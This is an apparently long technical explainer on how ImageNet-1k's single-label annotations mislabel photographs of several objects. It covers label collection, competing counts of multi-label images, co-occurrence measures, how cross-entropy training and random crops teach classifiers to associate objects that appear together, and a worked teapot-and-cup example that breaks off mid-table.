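# Images of several objects, one label each: how image classifiers learn to associate objects that appear together

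## One label for an image of several objects

Image classification is the task of assigning a photograph a class from a fixed list. The best-known list is that of ImageNet-1k, a collection of about 1.28 million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs, each labeled with exactly one of 1,000 classes. A photograph of a table laid for tea might show a teapot, a coffeepot and several cups. Each of these objects has its own ImageNet-1k class, so it is unclear which class should be the photograph's label.

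Nothing in the photograph determines which of the three labels is correct, but it will be given only one. A program that learns from many similar photographs labeled only "teapot" may come to treat a cup as evidence for that label. This problem arises from the single-label assumption, the assumption that exactly one class is correct for each image. The assumption is false for a multi-object image, which shows distinct objects from two or more of the classes in use.

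An image classifier today is nearly always a neural network, which performs a long series of calculations on an image's pixels using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. For ImageNet-1k, the network produces 1,000 raw scores called logits, one per class. Logits can be any size, positive or negative, so a last step called softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, which gives 1,000 positive numbers that add up to one. If the tea table gets a logit of 5 for teapot, 4 for coffeepot and 4 for cup, and the other 997 logits are so low that they add almost nothing to the total, softmax gives teapot about 58% and the other two about 21% each. If the logit for cup then rises and the others stay the same, the probability of teapot falls, even though adding a cup to the table would not remove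 the teapot.

Training goes through the labelled photographs many times, comparing these probabilities with each label and slightly adjusting the weights to give the labelled class a higher probability. Researchers then run the network on the validation photographs, which were not used in training. The top-1 accuracy is the share of these photographs for which the highest-scoring class matches the label. If the tea table is labelled "teapot", the answer "cup" counts as an error, just as "fire engine" would.

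Some of the error of an ImageNet classifier therefore has little to do with the quality of the classifier. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2021) point out in *Set-valued classification*, a survey of methods that return several classes at once, that a program forced to give one answer where several are right will necessarily have a higher error rate. They also distinguish one-label data from multi-label data. With one label per image, the probabilities of the classes must sum to one, even for a scene like the tea table that contains objects from several classes. Multi-label data has a yes or a no for every class in every image, so the probabilities that a teapot and a cup are present can both be close to one.

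### How ImageNet's photographs got their labels

The picture of the tea table came from a search for a class name, and nobody picked the best of 1,000 names for it. *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) describes the procedure. The researchers began with WordNet, a database of English that groups words of the same meaning and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, and sent the words for each class to several image search engines. A search engine would return only a few hundred to a thousand pictures per query, so they also searched for variants, such as "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound" for "whippet", and for translations in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. After removing duplicates within each class, they had an average of more than 10,000 candidate pictures per class.

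At this point, every candidate image already had a label, the class whose search query had retrieved it. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) call this the proposed label in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*. The remaining work was to remove the many candidates whose label was wrong, since Deng and colleagues put the accuracy of image search at around 10%.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, removed the unsuitable candidates. Each worker saw a set of candidate pictures with the definition of one class and a link to Wikipedia, and marked the pictures that contained an object of that class. Deng and colleagues wanted varied photographs, so the instructions encouraged workers to accept a picture regardless of clutter, hidden parts or the number of objects. Several workers voted on each picture. The number of votes needed depended on the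 class, because two yes votes out of two gave 97% confidence for "cat" but only 83% for "Burmese cat".

Workers never chose between labels and, as Tsipras and colleagues stress, did not know what the other classes were. If the query "teapot" found the photograph of the tea table, workers were asked about teapots, correctly said yes, and the photograph was labelled "teapot". The same photograph would have been labelled "cup" if the query "cup" had found it, and other workers would have been just as correct to say yes. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), who relabelled the whole validation set, likewise conclude in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* that the search query, rather than any property of the image, typically determined which of several valid labels an ImageNet-1k image received.

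Photographs that entered the collection twice provide direct evidence for this. In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) found 29 pairs of pixel-identical images in the validation set, and the two copies in every pair have different labels. A classifier that gives the same answer to the same pixels must get at least one copy in each pair wrong. They also show a nearly identical pair labeled "computer mouse" in the validation set and "mousetrap" in the training set. Some of these pairs may show only one object (a picture of a single laptop could have been collected for both "laptop" and "notebook"), but the picture alone does not determine the label in any of them.

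Tsipras and colleagues provided a second piece of evidence by asking the workers' question again about other classes. They took 10,000 validation photographs, used the answers of ten classifiers to collect about 14 possible labels for each, and had Mechanical Turk workers judge each label separately, in grids of 48 pictures, much as in the original procedure. For nearly 40% of the photographs, the workers accepted some other label at least as often as the official one. Part of this is confusion between similar classes, since few people can tell apart the 24 terrier breeds on the ImageNet-1k list. Still, a yes to the official label was weak evidence that no other label would fit.

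Asking workers a yes-or-no question about a single class for each image made a collection of this size possible. Asking about all 1,000 classes for each of the 1.28 million training photographs would have required about 1.28 billion answers, even with only one worker answering each question, and an untrained person can't choose from a list of 1,000 names. Deng and colleagues also had an independent group check 80 randomly chosen classes, and on average 99.7% of the pictures were correctly labelled. But that figure measures only whether a picture labelled "teapot" contains a teapot, so the photograph of the tea table counts as correct under "teapot" and would also count as correct under "cup".

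ImageNet-1k does not follow a rule that the single label should name the main object. Volkov and colleagues doubt that such a rule would work, because people disagree about which object is the main one and many photographs have several equally important objects. Size does not settle the question either, since their annotators marked a small hockey puck as an object that one notices at once, but not a doormat that fills most of its photograph.

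### Four situations in which a second label is right

An image can have a second valid label without containing a second object. Counts of "multi-label" images tend to combine four situations, and only one of them matches the tea table.

The simplest case is an image that shows several distinct objects. Kisel and colleagues reproduce a photograph labelled "computer mouse" that also shows objects from at least 11 other ImageNet-1k classes, including a desk and a monitor. The desk and monitor are distinct in that removing the monitor would still leave a desk.

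A part and its whole are harder to separate. "Car wheel" and "sports car" are both classes. A wheel can appear without a car, but a car almost always has wheels, so almost any photograph of a sports car deserves both labels, even if the car stands alone in a field. "Space bar" and "computer keyboard" are another such pair.

Near-synonyms give the same kind of object two labels. ImageNet-1k has separate classes for "laptop", which WordNet defines as a portable computer small enough to use in your lap, and "notebook", which it defines as a small compact portable computer. Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, on the training photographs labelled "laptop". It classified 35.8% of them as "laptop" and 44.6% as "notebook".

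Finally, two labels with different meanings can describe the same object. Volkov and colleagues give the example of a wool cardigan, which fits both the "cardigan" and "wool" classes, although neither implies the other. Other labels are nested. Every agaric is also a mushroom, for example, even though Kisel and colleagues note that the creators of ImageNet-1k claimed that none of its classes was a parent of another.

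Whether a network learns to treat a cup as evidence for a teapot is a question about distinct objects. A cup is neither part of a teapot nor another name for one, so raising the "teapot" score because of a cup is a mistake, even if it improves accuracy on ImageNet-1k. Raising the "sports car" score because of a wheel is ordinary recognition, since the wheel is part of the car. When a network wavers between "laptop" and "notebook", the cause is two labels for the same thing that it can't tell apart, rather than anything it has learnt about which objects appear together.

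These cases distort the measurements. The photograph of the computer mouse has 11 extra classes: computer keyboard, space bar, monitor, screen, notebook, laptop, iPod, desktop computer, website, printer and desk. Counting the space bar as part of the keyboard, the notebook as a laptop and the screen as a monitor leaves eight, and one of those is a website, which is presumably not an object on the desk. The photograph still shows many distinct objects, but the number of labels overstates how many.

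Published counts have the same problem, because each team used its own rule for what counts as a separate object. Tsipras and colleagues told their annotators to pick one label per object, which excludes most near-synonyms, but to treat a car and its wheel as two objects because both labels can apply at once. Volkov and colleagues accept either of two synonymous classes, and give a woollen cardigan both of its labels. They count 16,666 multi-label images, a third of the validation photographs. Of these, 15,754 have a second marked region with its own label, and the other 912, about 5%, are included because a single object has several labels. Excluding those 912 is a small correction, and it still leaves images in which the second object is part of the first, such as a wheel or a space bar.

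### Why the ImageNet challenge allowed five answers

The organisers of the yearly ImageNet competition knew about the problem from the start. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2015) explain that labelling every object in every photograph would have cost too much, and give the example of a photograph labelled "strawberry" that shows both a strawberry and an apple. A program has no basis for choosing which of the two to name. The organisers therefore let each program return five classes per photograph and counted the answer as correct if the label was among them. In the early years they also computed top-1 error, but from 2012 on they used only this top-5 score.

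This works well for the tea table, where a program that returns teapot, coffeepot, cup and two more names is scored as correct whichever query found the photograph. But the program gets five guesses for every photograph, and Chzhen and colleagues object that there is generally no reason to return exactly five classes, or any other number fixed in advance. A photograph of one terrier on a lawn has one correct answer. A program that cannot distinguish terrier breeds can list five of them, and if the right one comes fifth, it gets the same score as a program that identified the breed.

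The top-5 rule was meant to avoid penalizing a classifier for naming a different object in the picture from the one in the label. To measure how often it does this, Tsipras and colleagues took the photographs on which a classifier's first answer missed the label but one of its next four matched it. They then counted how often the first answer and the label named two different objects that people could both see in the picture. For the more recent classifiers they tested, this was about 20% of the photographs. The most accurate, EfficientNet-B7, had a top-1 accuracy of 84.6% and a top-5 accuracy of 97.0%. If the 20% holds for it, only about 2.5 of the 12.4 points between the two scores correct for images of several objects. The other ten include minor confusions, such as answering "notebook" for a laptop, but also plain errors about a single object, which the top-5 score hides.

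Allowing five answers changes how the organisers mark a finished classifier but does not affect its training. In the training set, the picture of the tea table still has only the label "teapot". Each time the classifier sees it, training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of "teapot" for a picture full of cups.

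## How many images hold several labelled objects, and which objects share them

Photographs like the one of the tea table are common in ImageNet-1k, but published counts of them differ by more than a factor of two. The highest count is from Volkov and colleagues, who classify 33.3% of the validation photographs as multi-label. For earlier work on the same collection, they list 21.6% for Tsipras and colleagues, 18.3% for the labels that Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues published in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), and 14.9% for ReaL, the label sets from Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues' *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020). All four teams used the same photographs, so the spread must come from differences in which labels people could choose from, how many of the photographs people looked at, and what it took for an object to count.

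### Why four counts of the same photographs disagree

ReaL gives the lowest count, and people looked at only half of its photographs. Beyer and colleagues began with 19 classifiers. For each photograph, they collected every classifier's top answer, some other high-scoring classes, and the original label, for an average of 13 candidates. To shorten the list, they had five computer vision experts label 256 photographs, then searched for the group of classifiers that produced the fewest wrong candidates while covering at least 97% of the experts' labels. The resulting group of six classifiers produced 7.4 candidates per photograph, of which a little over a quarter were right.

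Beyer and colleagues kept the original label without human review for the 25,111 photographs where these classifiers all agreed with it. For each of the other 24,889, five crowd workers saw up to eight candidate labels at a time and answered yes if they were 95% sure the object was there, no if they were 95% sure it was not, and maybe otherwise. A statistical model then estimated how often each worker erred and combined the answers accordingly. For animals, the original label counted as a sixth worker. This process produced 57,553 labels on 46,837 photographs and left the other 3,163 with none.

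In ReaL, 7,443 photographs have two or more labels. That is 14.9% of all 50,000 photographs, 15.9% of the 46,837 that kept a label, and 29.9% of the 24,889 that people reviewed. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) uses the second percentage, rounded to "around 16%". Beyer and colleagues report approximately 29% for the images they re-annotated, which is close only to the third percentage and does not match it exactly.

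The figure of 14.9% is calculated as if none of the 25,111 unreviewed photographs shows a second object. This is doubtful, because six classifiers trained on single labels can all predict "teapot" for a table full of cups. In *Unlocking ImageNet's Multi-Object Nature*, Chen, Harun and Kanan (2026) labelled the validation photographs automatically, compared the result with ReaL, and had a doctoral student inspect 250 photographs, 50 from each of five levels of agreement. They estimate that ReaL lacks at least one valid label on 12.3% of the photographs, and has both a missing label and a wrong one on another 3.1%. For example, ReaL lists only "teapot" for one photograph labelled "teapot", but the automatic method also found a tray.

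If all of those photographs now have a single ReaL label, the true share of multi-label photographs would be about 30% instead of 15%. Some of them must already have two labels, which would make the share lower. But Chen and colleagues treated ReaL as complete for the 62.9% of photographs where their own labels matched it, so the estimate leaves out any object that both methods missed.

Tsipras and colleagues first had workers vote separately on each candidate label for all 10,000 of their photographs. If the original label had more than twice the votes of any other, the photograph was counted as showing one object and not examined further. This would include a photograph in which nine workers saw a teapot and only four also noticed the cup behind it. The remaining 6,761 photographs went to nine workers each, who saw a short list of candidates side by side and chose one label per distinct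 object. A majority vote determined the number of objects. This gave 2,156 photographs with two or more, which is 21.6% of the 10,000 but 31.9% of the 6,761 examined more closely. The second figure is close to the 29.9% for the photographs that people reviewed for ReaL.

Five people trained for the task labelled 40,000 photographs for Shankar and colleagues' count, which covered images from the validation set and from a later test set called ImageNetV2. TensorFlow, a machine-learning library that distributes the labels, has separate lists of correct, wrong and unclear labels for each photograph, so the five presumably judged proposed labels instead of writing down whatever they saw. Volkov and colleagues' figure of 18.3% comes from 3,657 photographs with several labels among 20,000 from the validation set.

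Anzaku and colleagues attribute a figure of 30.0% to the same work and trace it to a random sample of 1,000 validation photographs. The difference from 18.3%, which describes the labels on 20,000 photographs, is too large to be explained by chance. If 18.3% of the photographs had several labels, a random sample of 1,000 would almost always include between 145 and 220 of them, rather than 300. The labellers may have studied the smaller sample more thoroughly or counted by a broader rule, so the two figures shouldn't be used interchangeably.

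Volkov and colleagues are the only team whose annotators looked at all 50,000 photographs. They trained seven people in-house and gave each one groups of related classes to study before labelling. For each photograph, the annotators could see up to five boxes from an object detector and OpenCLIP's 20 best guesses, with example pictures, but they could ignore these and draw their own boxes. At first they had to label every visible object. Some objects were only a few dozen pixels wide and recognisable only from context, such as a minivan and its wheels below a balloon, or the socks of people at a fountain, so the labels depended on how hard each annotator had looked. The team changed the rule to objects that stand out on first viewing, which they describe elsewhere as anything a person notices within five seconds. Reflections count, so a television visible only in a barbershop mirror is one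 of that photograph's labels.

Volkov and colleagues attribute their high rate to the exhaustive labelling they began with. A second round of checking was still under way when they published, so some of the tiny objects may remain in the data, although the team expected only minor changes from it. The 33.3% is therefore probably a little high by their own later rule.

Still, three different procedures give figures near 30% when people look closely at the images: 30.0% in the sample of a thousand, at most about 30% for ReaL with its missing labels added, and 33.3% for the full relabelling. About three photographs in ten is a reasonable estimate, and the 14.9% that papers often repeat is too low.

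Near-synonyms and pairs such as a car and its parts account for only a small share of ReaL's 7,443 multi-label photographs. Chen and colleagues went through the pairs of classes that most often appear together in ReaL and picked out about 35 that are near-synonyms, part and whole, or otherwise overlapping. "Sunglass" and "sunglasses" top the list with 153 photographs, followed by "laptop" and "notebook" with 135. The counts for the whole list add up to 1,098, so at most 15% of the multi-label photographs contain such a pair. The other 85% don't all show separate objects, like the cup and the teapot, because the list leaves out look-alike animals, and ReaL sometimes gives a single dog two breed names.

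### The training set and ImageNetV2

There is less evidence for the training photographs, because relabelling them all by hand costs too much. Chen and colleagues relabelled them with a program that finds regions likely to hold an object and gives each region one class. Counting only labels to which the program assigned a probability of at least 50%, they found two or more labels on 20.5% of the photographs (about 260,000).

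The program gives each region only one label, so a laptop can't also be labelled a notebook, and a car's wheels usually aren't labelled separately. This removes most double labels for a single object and brings the count closer to the number of distinct objects. The count still has errors in both directions. The program misses small objects and objects that touch each other, which lowers the count. It also sometimes gives an object outside the 1,000 classes the nearest name available, such as "teddy bear" for any stuffed toy, which raises it. Where the program found more labels than ReaL on the validation photographs, the student judged 74% of the extra ones to be correct. The 20.5% is therefore a rough figure, but it shows that the problem also occurs outside the validation set.

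ImageNetV2 is a set of 10,000 newer photographs that another team gathered in 2019, following the original procedure as closely as it could. Anzaku and colleagues find that about 48% of these photographs have more than one valid label, three times the share they give for the original validation set. The table compares the label sets by the number of labels per photograph.

| Labels | Photographs | One label | Two | Three | Four or more |
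|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beyer and colleagues (ReaL) | validation | 84.1% | 11.5% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| Volkov and colleagues | validation | 65.4% | 17.6% | 8.5% | 8.6% |
| Chen and colleagues (automatic) | training | 78.9% | 17.8% | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| Anzaku and colleagues | ImageNetV2 | 51.5% | 24.2% | 13.2% | 11.1% |

(Photographs without any label are left out, except in the training set, where they make up the missing 0.6%.)

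The two rows for the validation set differ most on crowded photographs. Volkov and colleagues report about 1.6 times as many photographs with exactly two labels as ReaL does, but nearly six times as many with four or more. The objects people miss in a quick look are most often the fourth or fifth in a cluttered scene, such as a desk.

The gap between 16% and 48% probably also comes mostly from different labelling methods. The 16% comes from ReaL, which includes 25,111 unreviewed photographs, and the 48% comes from a separate labelling effort with its own rules. Shankar and colleagues used the same labellers for both collections, and Anzaku and colleagues report the resulting figures as 30.0% for the validation set and 34.4% for ImageNetV2. ImageNetV2 may well be somewhat more crowded, but with a thousand photographs from each collection, a difference of 4.4 points is only just larger than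 chance would produce.

### Measuring how often two classes share photographs

An overall percentage doesn't show which objects appear together. For that, take two classes a and b, and let n(a) be the number of photographs that show an object of class a, n(b) the number that show one of class b, n(a,b) the number that show both, and N the number of photographs in all. Three measures are in common use:

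- P(b|a) = n(a,b) / n(a), the share of photographs with a that also have b
- P(a|b) = n(a,b) / n(b), the share of photographs with b that also have a
- lift = N × n(a,b) / (n(a) × n(b)), the number of shared photographs divided by the number to expect if a and b appeared independently

A lift of 1 means the two classes appear together as often as expected by chance, and co-occurrence means a lift above 1. Lift is the same in both directions, but the conditional frequencies P(b|a) and P(a|b) can differ greatly.

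Chen and colleagues give the counts for a simple case. In ReaL, 61 photographs show a convertible, 232 show a car wheel and 35 have both labels. So 57% of the photographs with a convertible have a car wheel, but only 15% of those with a car wheel have a convertible, because many other vehicles have wheels too. With N = 46,837, the lift is about 116. (Nearly every convertible has a wheel in view, so the 57% is presumably another sign of labels that ReaL lacks.)

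Beyer and colleagues report 40% for the same pair, from the same labels. They seem to have used only the photographs originally labelled "convertible", whereas Chen and colleagues used every photograph that shows one. Including photographs labelled "car wheel" raises the percentage, because any convertible in them appears with a car wheel. For training, the relevant co-occurrence figure is the one for photographs labelled with a class, not for all those that show it.

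The desktop computer is the most striking case in the tables of Beyer and colleagues. A monitor appears in 87% of its photographs, a computer keyboard in 78% and a desk in more than 75%, so at least 62% must show both a monitor and a desk. A monitor appears in only 0.5% of all ReaL photographs, so its lift with the desktop computer is about 180.

Most photographs that show a monitor don't have the original label "desktop computer", although photographs with that label nearly always show a monitor. The ReaL labels include a monitor for 227 photographs, and at most 50 of these, fewer than one in four, can have the original label "desktop computer", because the validation set has only 50 photographs per class.

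Lift is misleading when the counts are small. In ReaL, 140 photographs have a cup, 54 have a measuring cup, and three have both. By chance, about 0.16 photographs would have both, so the lift is about 19, even though only 2% of the photographs with a cup also have a measuring cup. Three photographs are also very little evidence. With 1,000 classes and a few dozen photographs of each, any pair that appears together a handful of times gets a high lift, so lift should be read together with the raw count and both conditional frequencies.

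Since only 50 validation photographs have the label "cup", at least 90 of the 140 photographs that show a cup have some other label. By the same arithmetic, so do at least 177 of the 227 photographs that show a monitor and at least 182 of the 232 that show a car wheel. If the training set is similar, most of the cups a network is trained on appear in photographs labelled as something else.

These unnamed objects are often prominent. Tsipras and colleagues also asked their workers to pick the main object, and for 650 of the 2,156 multi-object photographs, most workers picked something other than the labelled object. For example, photographs of the pickelhaube, a spiked German helmet, often show a soldier in full dress, and the workers tended to choose "military uniform". This pair is also lopsided, since the helmet is not common in photographs of uniforms.

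Crowding also varies a great deal between classes. Beyer and colleagues calculated, for each class, how often a label picked at random from a photograph's ReaL labels would match the original label. After excluding animals that are hard to tell apart, they found 253 classes, including the near-synonyms, where the two would match less than 90% of the time. Cucumbers share 20% of their photographs with zucchini and 9% with bell peppers, and swings share 12% with chains. Muzzles share photographs most often with German shepherds and holsters, at 5% each.

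### Sharing a photograph, looking alike and belonging to one category

Two classes can be related in ways other than sharing photographs. They can look alike, so that people or classifiers mistake one for the other. They can also belong to the same category, such as dogs or furniture, whether or not they look alike. These relations often occur together, so they are easy to confuse in the data.

Desks and monitors very often appear in the same photograph, but one is furniture and the other is an electronic device, and nobody confuses them. Hammers and nails, which Beyer and colleagues list among the classes that often appear together, don't look alike either. In contrast, Volkov and colleagues describe two desert snakes, the Saharan horned viper and the sidewinder, as nearly identical to a non-expert, because they evolved the same features separately. The snakes live on different continents,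 so a photograph of both would be very unusual. One validation photograph is labelled "Saharan horned viper", and the team could correct it to "sidewinder" only by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

Counts of shared labels do not reliably separate photographs of two objects from photographs of one object that got two names. If a worker can't tell which of two snakes is in a photograph and accepts both names, the photograph adds to the count of pairs just as a photograph of a desk with a monitor on it does. Chen and colleagues looked at photographs for which ReaL had labels that their own method lacked, and traced 56% of these cases to classes that overlap or are hard to tell apart. Some of the 20% of cucumber photographs also labelled zucchini may likewise show a single green vegetable. Tsipras and colleagues avoided most of this double labelling by asking for one label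 per distinct object. The boxes that Volkov and colleagues drew also help, because they show whether two labels belong to the same box or to separate ones.

Tsipras and colleagues provide the best evidence that sharing photographs is itself a cause of confusion. They sorted the 1,000 classes by hand into 11 broad categories, such as dogs, devices, clothes, and structures and furnishings. They then recorded how often people asked to choose the main object gave an answer from a different category than the original label, and how often ResNet-50, a standard classifier, did the same. Both did this often for certain pairs of categories that have little in common in meaning, and these were largely the same pairs whose objects share photographs. A person who answers "desk" for a photograph labelled "monitor" has probably named the other object rather than mistaken one for the other.

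This reasoning is less helpful within a category. Tsipras and colleagues found that people made more errors than the classifier within categories, particularly among dog breeds, and a wrong breed usually means that the dogs look alike. But objects from different classes in the same category can also appear in one photograph, and then an error could come from either their resemblance or their appearing together.

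The cup, the coffee mug, the coffeepot and the teapot are a hard case because they look alike and also appear together. They all hold hot drinks, stand on the same tables, and have handles, rounded bodies and similar glazes. If a network gives "teapot" a high score for a photograph of a cup, it may have learned that cups tend to stand next to teapots, or it may have mistaken the cup's handle and glaze for those of a teapot. It may also have learned features common to crockery in general. We can't tell from the score alone which explanation is right. When a photograph of a bare desk raises the score for "monitor", resemblance is a much less likely explanation, so pairs like desk and monitor are cleaner tests of whether a network has learned which objects appear together.

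There are few published counts for the tea and coffee classes. Besides the cup and the measuring cup, the list by Chen and colleagues has espresso in 57 photographs and the espresso maker in 41, with three photographs in common. It has no entry for the teapot, the coffeepot or the coffee mug. The list covers only pairs whose definitions overlap, so pairs missing from it may still appear together often. It also omits the pair of espresso and cup, which must often share photographs. The tea table is therefore only an illustration of the problem, and the desktop computer is the measured example.

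## What training teaches when only one of the objects is named

Training on the photograph of the tea table raises the score for "teapot" and lowers the score for "cup", although the cup is in plain view. This happens because training adjusts the network to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the network's probabilities fit the label. The standard loss for ImageNet-1k is cross-entropy, minus the natural logarithm of the probability that softmax gives to the labelled class. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

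The tea table's logits of 5, 4 and 4 gave "teapot" a probability of about 0.58, so the loss is −log 0.58, or about 0.55. The calculation uses only the probability of "teapot", but the probability of "cup" still matters because a higher one leaves less for "teapot".

### One training step on the tea table

To reduce the loss, training needs its gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if a particular number in the network rose slightly. It then moves each weight a small step in the opposite direction. Write z_k for the logit of class k, p_k for its softmax probability, and y_k for the label, which is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the other 999. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

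- loss = −z_label + log(sum of e^(z_j) over all classes j)

If z_k rises slightly, the first term falls at a rate of 1 when k is the labelled class and stays the same otherwise, so it contributes −y_k to the gradient. The second term rises at a rate of e^(z_k) divided by the sum, which is exactly p_k. Therefore

- gradient of the loss for z_k = p_k − y_k

For the tea table, the gradient is 0.58 − 1 = −0.42 for "teapot" and 0.21 − 0 = 0.21 for both "cup" and "coffeepot". A step against the gradient raises the teapot logit and lowers the other two. The formula contains only the network's probabilities and the label, so the gradient for "cup" would still be 0.21 if there were no cup on the table and the network had given "cup" the same probability by mistake.

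The network's last layer computes the logits from a list of features, numbers that measure how strongly certain visual patterns are present in the photograph. Each class has one weight per feature, and its logit is the sum of each feature times its weight, plus a constant. If h is the list of features and w_k is the list of weights for class k, the gradient for w_k is (p_k − y_k) × h. The step therefore adds a multiple of the whole feature list to the weights for "teapot" and subtracts a multiple of the same list from the weights for "cup".

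Suppose one feature responds to spouts and has the value 2 in this photograph, another responds to cup rims and has the value 1, and the step size is 0.1. The "teapot" weights rise by about 0.085 for spouts and 0.042 for cup rims. The "cup" weights fall by about 0.042 for spouts and 0.021 for cup rims. If the next photograph shows a cup alone, the network will give it a slightly higher score for "teapot" and a slightly lower one for "cup" than it would have before this update.

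Other photographs push back. A cup on its own with the label "cup" adds the rim feature to the weights for "cup" and subtracts some of it from the weights for "teapot". The weights settle when these pushes cancel over the whole training set. For a feature that is 1 when a cup is in view and 0 otherwise, they cancel when the average probability of "teapot" over all photographs with a cup equals the share of those photographs that have the label "teapot". (This leaves aside weight decay, a common addition to training that pulls all weights towards zero.)

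A network could reach that average either by recognising the teapots in some of these photographs, without using the cups, or by assigning a small probability to "teapot" in every photograph with a cup. The gradient of a single step does not determine which happens.

### How the error reaches the cup's pixels

The step also changes the earlier layers, which compute the features from the pixels. Many image classifiers, including ResNet-50, compute a separate feature list for each position on a coarse grid over the picture, and then average the lists. This is called global average pooling. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, ResNet-50's grid has 7 by 7 positions, so the number of positions, N, is 49. If f_i is the feature list at position i, then

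- h = (1/N) × (sum of f_i over all positions i)

The last layer only multiplies and adds, so the network can compute a score for every class at every position and average the scores afterwards without changing its output. In *Spatial Consistency Loss for Training Multi-Label Classifiers from Single-Label Annotations*, Verelst, Rubenstein and colleagues (2022) use these scores to draw a map for each class, with high values where the network detects the object.

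The gradient for the features at one position follows from the chain rule. Each logit contributes its own gradient, p_k − y_k, multiplied by the rate at which the logit depends on f_i, which is w_k/N:

- gradient of the loss for f_i = (1/N) × (sum of (p_k − y_k) × w_k over all classes k)

The right-hand side does not depend on i, so all 49 positions receive the same gradient. For the tea table, the step pushes every position's features in the direction 0.42 × w_teapot − 0.21 × w_cup − 0.21 × w_coffeepot, divided by 49. This is useful at the teapot's positions, but it also makes the features at the cup's positions look more like a teapot's and less like a cup's, and it pushes the features of the bare tablecloth in the same direction. If "teapot" and "cup" were the only classes with any probability, the push would be a multiple of w_teapot − w_cup, which always raises the teapot score relative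 to the cup score at each position.

The error passes back from each position through the earlier layers to the filters, the small sets of weights that respond to edges, curves and textures in the pixels. At each position, it corrects only the filters that responded there. Where the cup is, the correction tends to make a cup look more like a teapot to the network. The network applies the same filters everywhere in every photograph, so photographs labelled "cup" correct them in the opposite direction.

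In a deep network, the features at each position also draw on a wide area of the image, so those at the cup's position may already contain information about the teapot beside it. The network can then respond to the gradient by learning to detect the nearby teapot, which is legitimate evidence, rather than by confusing cups with teapots. The equal gradient therefore makes a false association possible at the cup's position but doesn't guarantee it.

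Chen and colleagues ran into this problem when they built their automatic labeller. They report that giving every region of a photograph the same label led to severe overfitting, and the labeller predicted that label even for background. In their example, a photograph of a guinea pig, the whole-image classifier EVA02 gave three different regions almost the same probability of "guinea pig" (0.72, 0.71 and 0.73). The pooling formula doesn't describe EVA02 exactly, because EVA02 is a transformer, a kind of network that mixes information between positions in every layer. But a label for a whole picture gives a transformer no more information about where the object is than it gives a network that the formula does describe.

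### Crops that leave out the teapot

Standard training often crops the labelled object, such as the teapot, out of the picture. Each time a photograph comes up, the program cuts out a random rectangle, resizes it to a fixed size, and trains the network on that, so that the network never gets exactly the same picture twice. The rectangle keeps the label of the whole photograph, even when the labelled object is no longer in it. Verelst and colleagues show a photograph labelled "zebra" in which a crop removes the zebras and leaves a giraffe.

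Yun, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Re-labeling ImageNet*, measured how often random crops miss the labelled object. They drew 100 crops from each of the 50,000 validation photographs, using the usual setting in which a crop covers 8% to 100% of the photograph's area, and compared each crop with the box around the labelled object. They found that 8% of the crops did not overlap the box at all.

They also report that only 23.5% of the crops had an intersection over union above 50%. This measure divides the area the crop and the box share by the total area they cover together. A crop can score low even when it shows nothing but the object. For example, if a teapot fills the whole photograph and the crop covers a quarter of it, the score is only 25%. The 8% is therefore a better guide to how often the label is wrong for the crop, although it doesn't count crops that contain only an unrecognisable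 corner of the object.

If the same is true of the training photographs, a typical run of 90 passes through the data includes each photograph about seven times without its labelled object. Most of these crops probably show only background. About 20% of the training photographs contain more than one object, according to Chen and colleagues' automatic labels. If crops miss the labelled object as often in these photographs as in others, between one and two crops in a hundred, or about 20,000 per pass, come from a multi-object photograph and leave out the labelled object. The number that show another object instead could be lower, because some of these crops will contain no object at all, or higher, because objects in crowded photographs tend to be smaller and easier to miss.

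These crops have a large effect for their number. Suppose the network sensibly gives a crop with only the cup a probability of 0.8 for "cup" and 0.1 for "teapot". The label is still "teapot", so the gradient is −0.9 for "teapot" and 0.8 for "cup". Compared with the full tea table, the push towards "teapot" is about twice as strong and the push away from "cup" is nearly four times as strong. Because the crop contains no teapot, all the features that the step adds to the weights for "teapot" come from the cup and the tablecloth.

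### A worked example with teapots, cups and dogs

The training steps show which way each photograph pushes the network, but not where the network ends up. To work that out, consider an invented collection with only three classes and 1,000 photographs per label. All the photographs labelled "teapot" show a teapot, and 300 also show a cup. All those labelled "cup" show a cup, and 100 also show a teapot. Of those labelled "dog", 10 show a cup and none shows a teapot.

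Suppose first that the network detects teapots and cups perfectly and uses only these detections to choose a label. Then it must give the same probabilities for all 400 photographs that show both objects, of which 300 are labelled "teapot" and 100 "cup". If it gives "teapot" a probability p in each, the gradients for the teapot logit add up to 400p − 300, which is zero when p is 0.75. The average loss is therefore lowest, at 0.56, when the network gives 0.75 to "teapot" and 0.25 to "cup". Giving "teapot" 0.9 would raise the average loss to 0.65, because of the 100 photographs labelled "cup".

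Yun and colleagues give the general rule. If a share q_k of the photographs that look alike to the network have label k, cross-entropy is lowest when p_k = q_k for every class. The network's ideal output is therefore the probability that each class is the label, not the probability that the object is present, which in these 400 photographs is 1 for both the teapot and the cup.

If the network detected every object, a cup on its own would be no evidence for "teapot" in this collection, because every photograph labelled "teapot" contains a teapot. Real networks miss some objects. Suppose the network misses 20% of the teapots, whether or not a cup is beside them, and still finds every cup. The 3,000 photographs then fall into four groups.

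| What the network detects | Labelled "teapot" | Labelled "cup" | Labelled "dog" | Best probability of "teapot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teapot and cup | 240 | 80 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Teapot only | 560 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Cup only | 60 | 920 | 10 | 0.06 |
| Neither | 140 | 0 | 990 | 0.12 |

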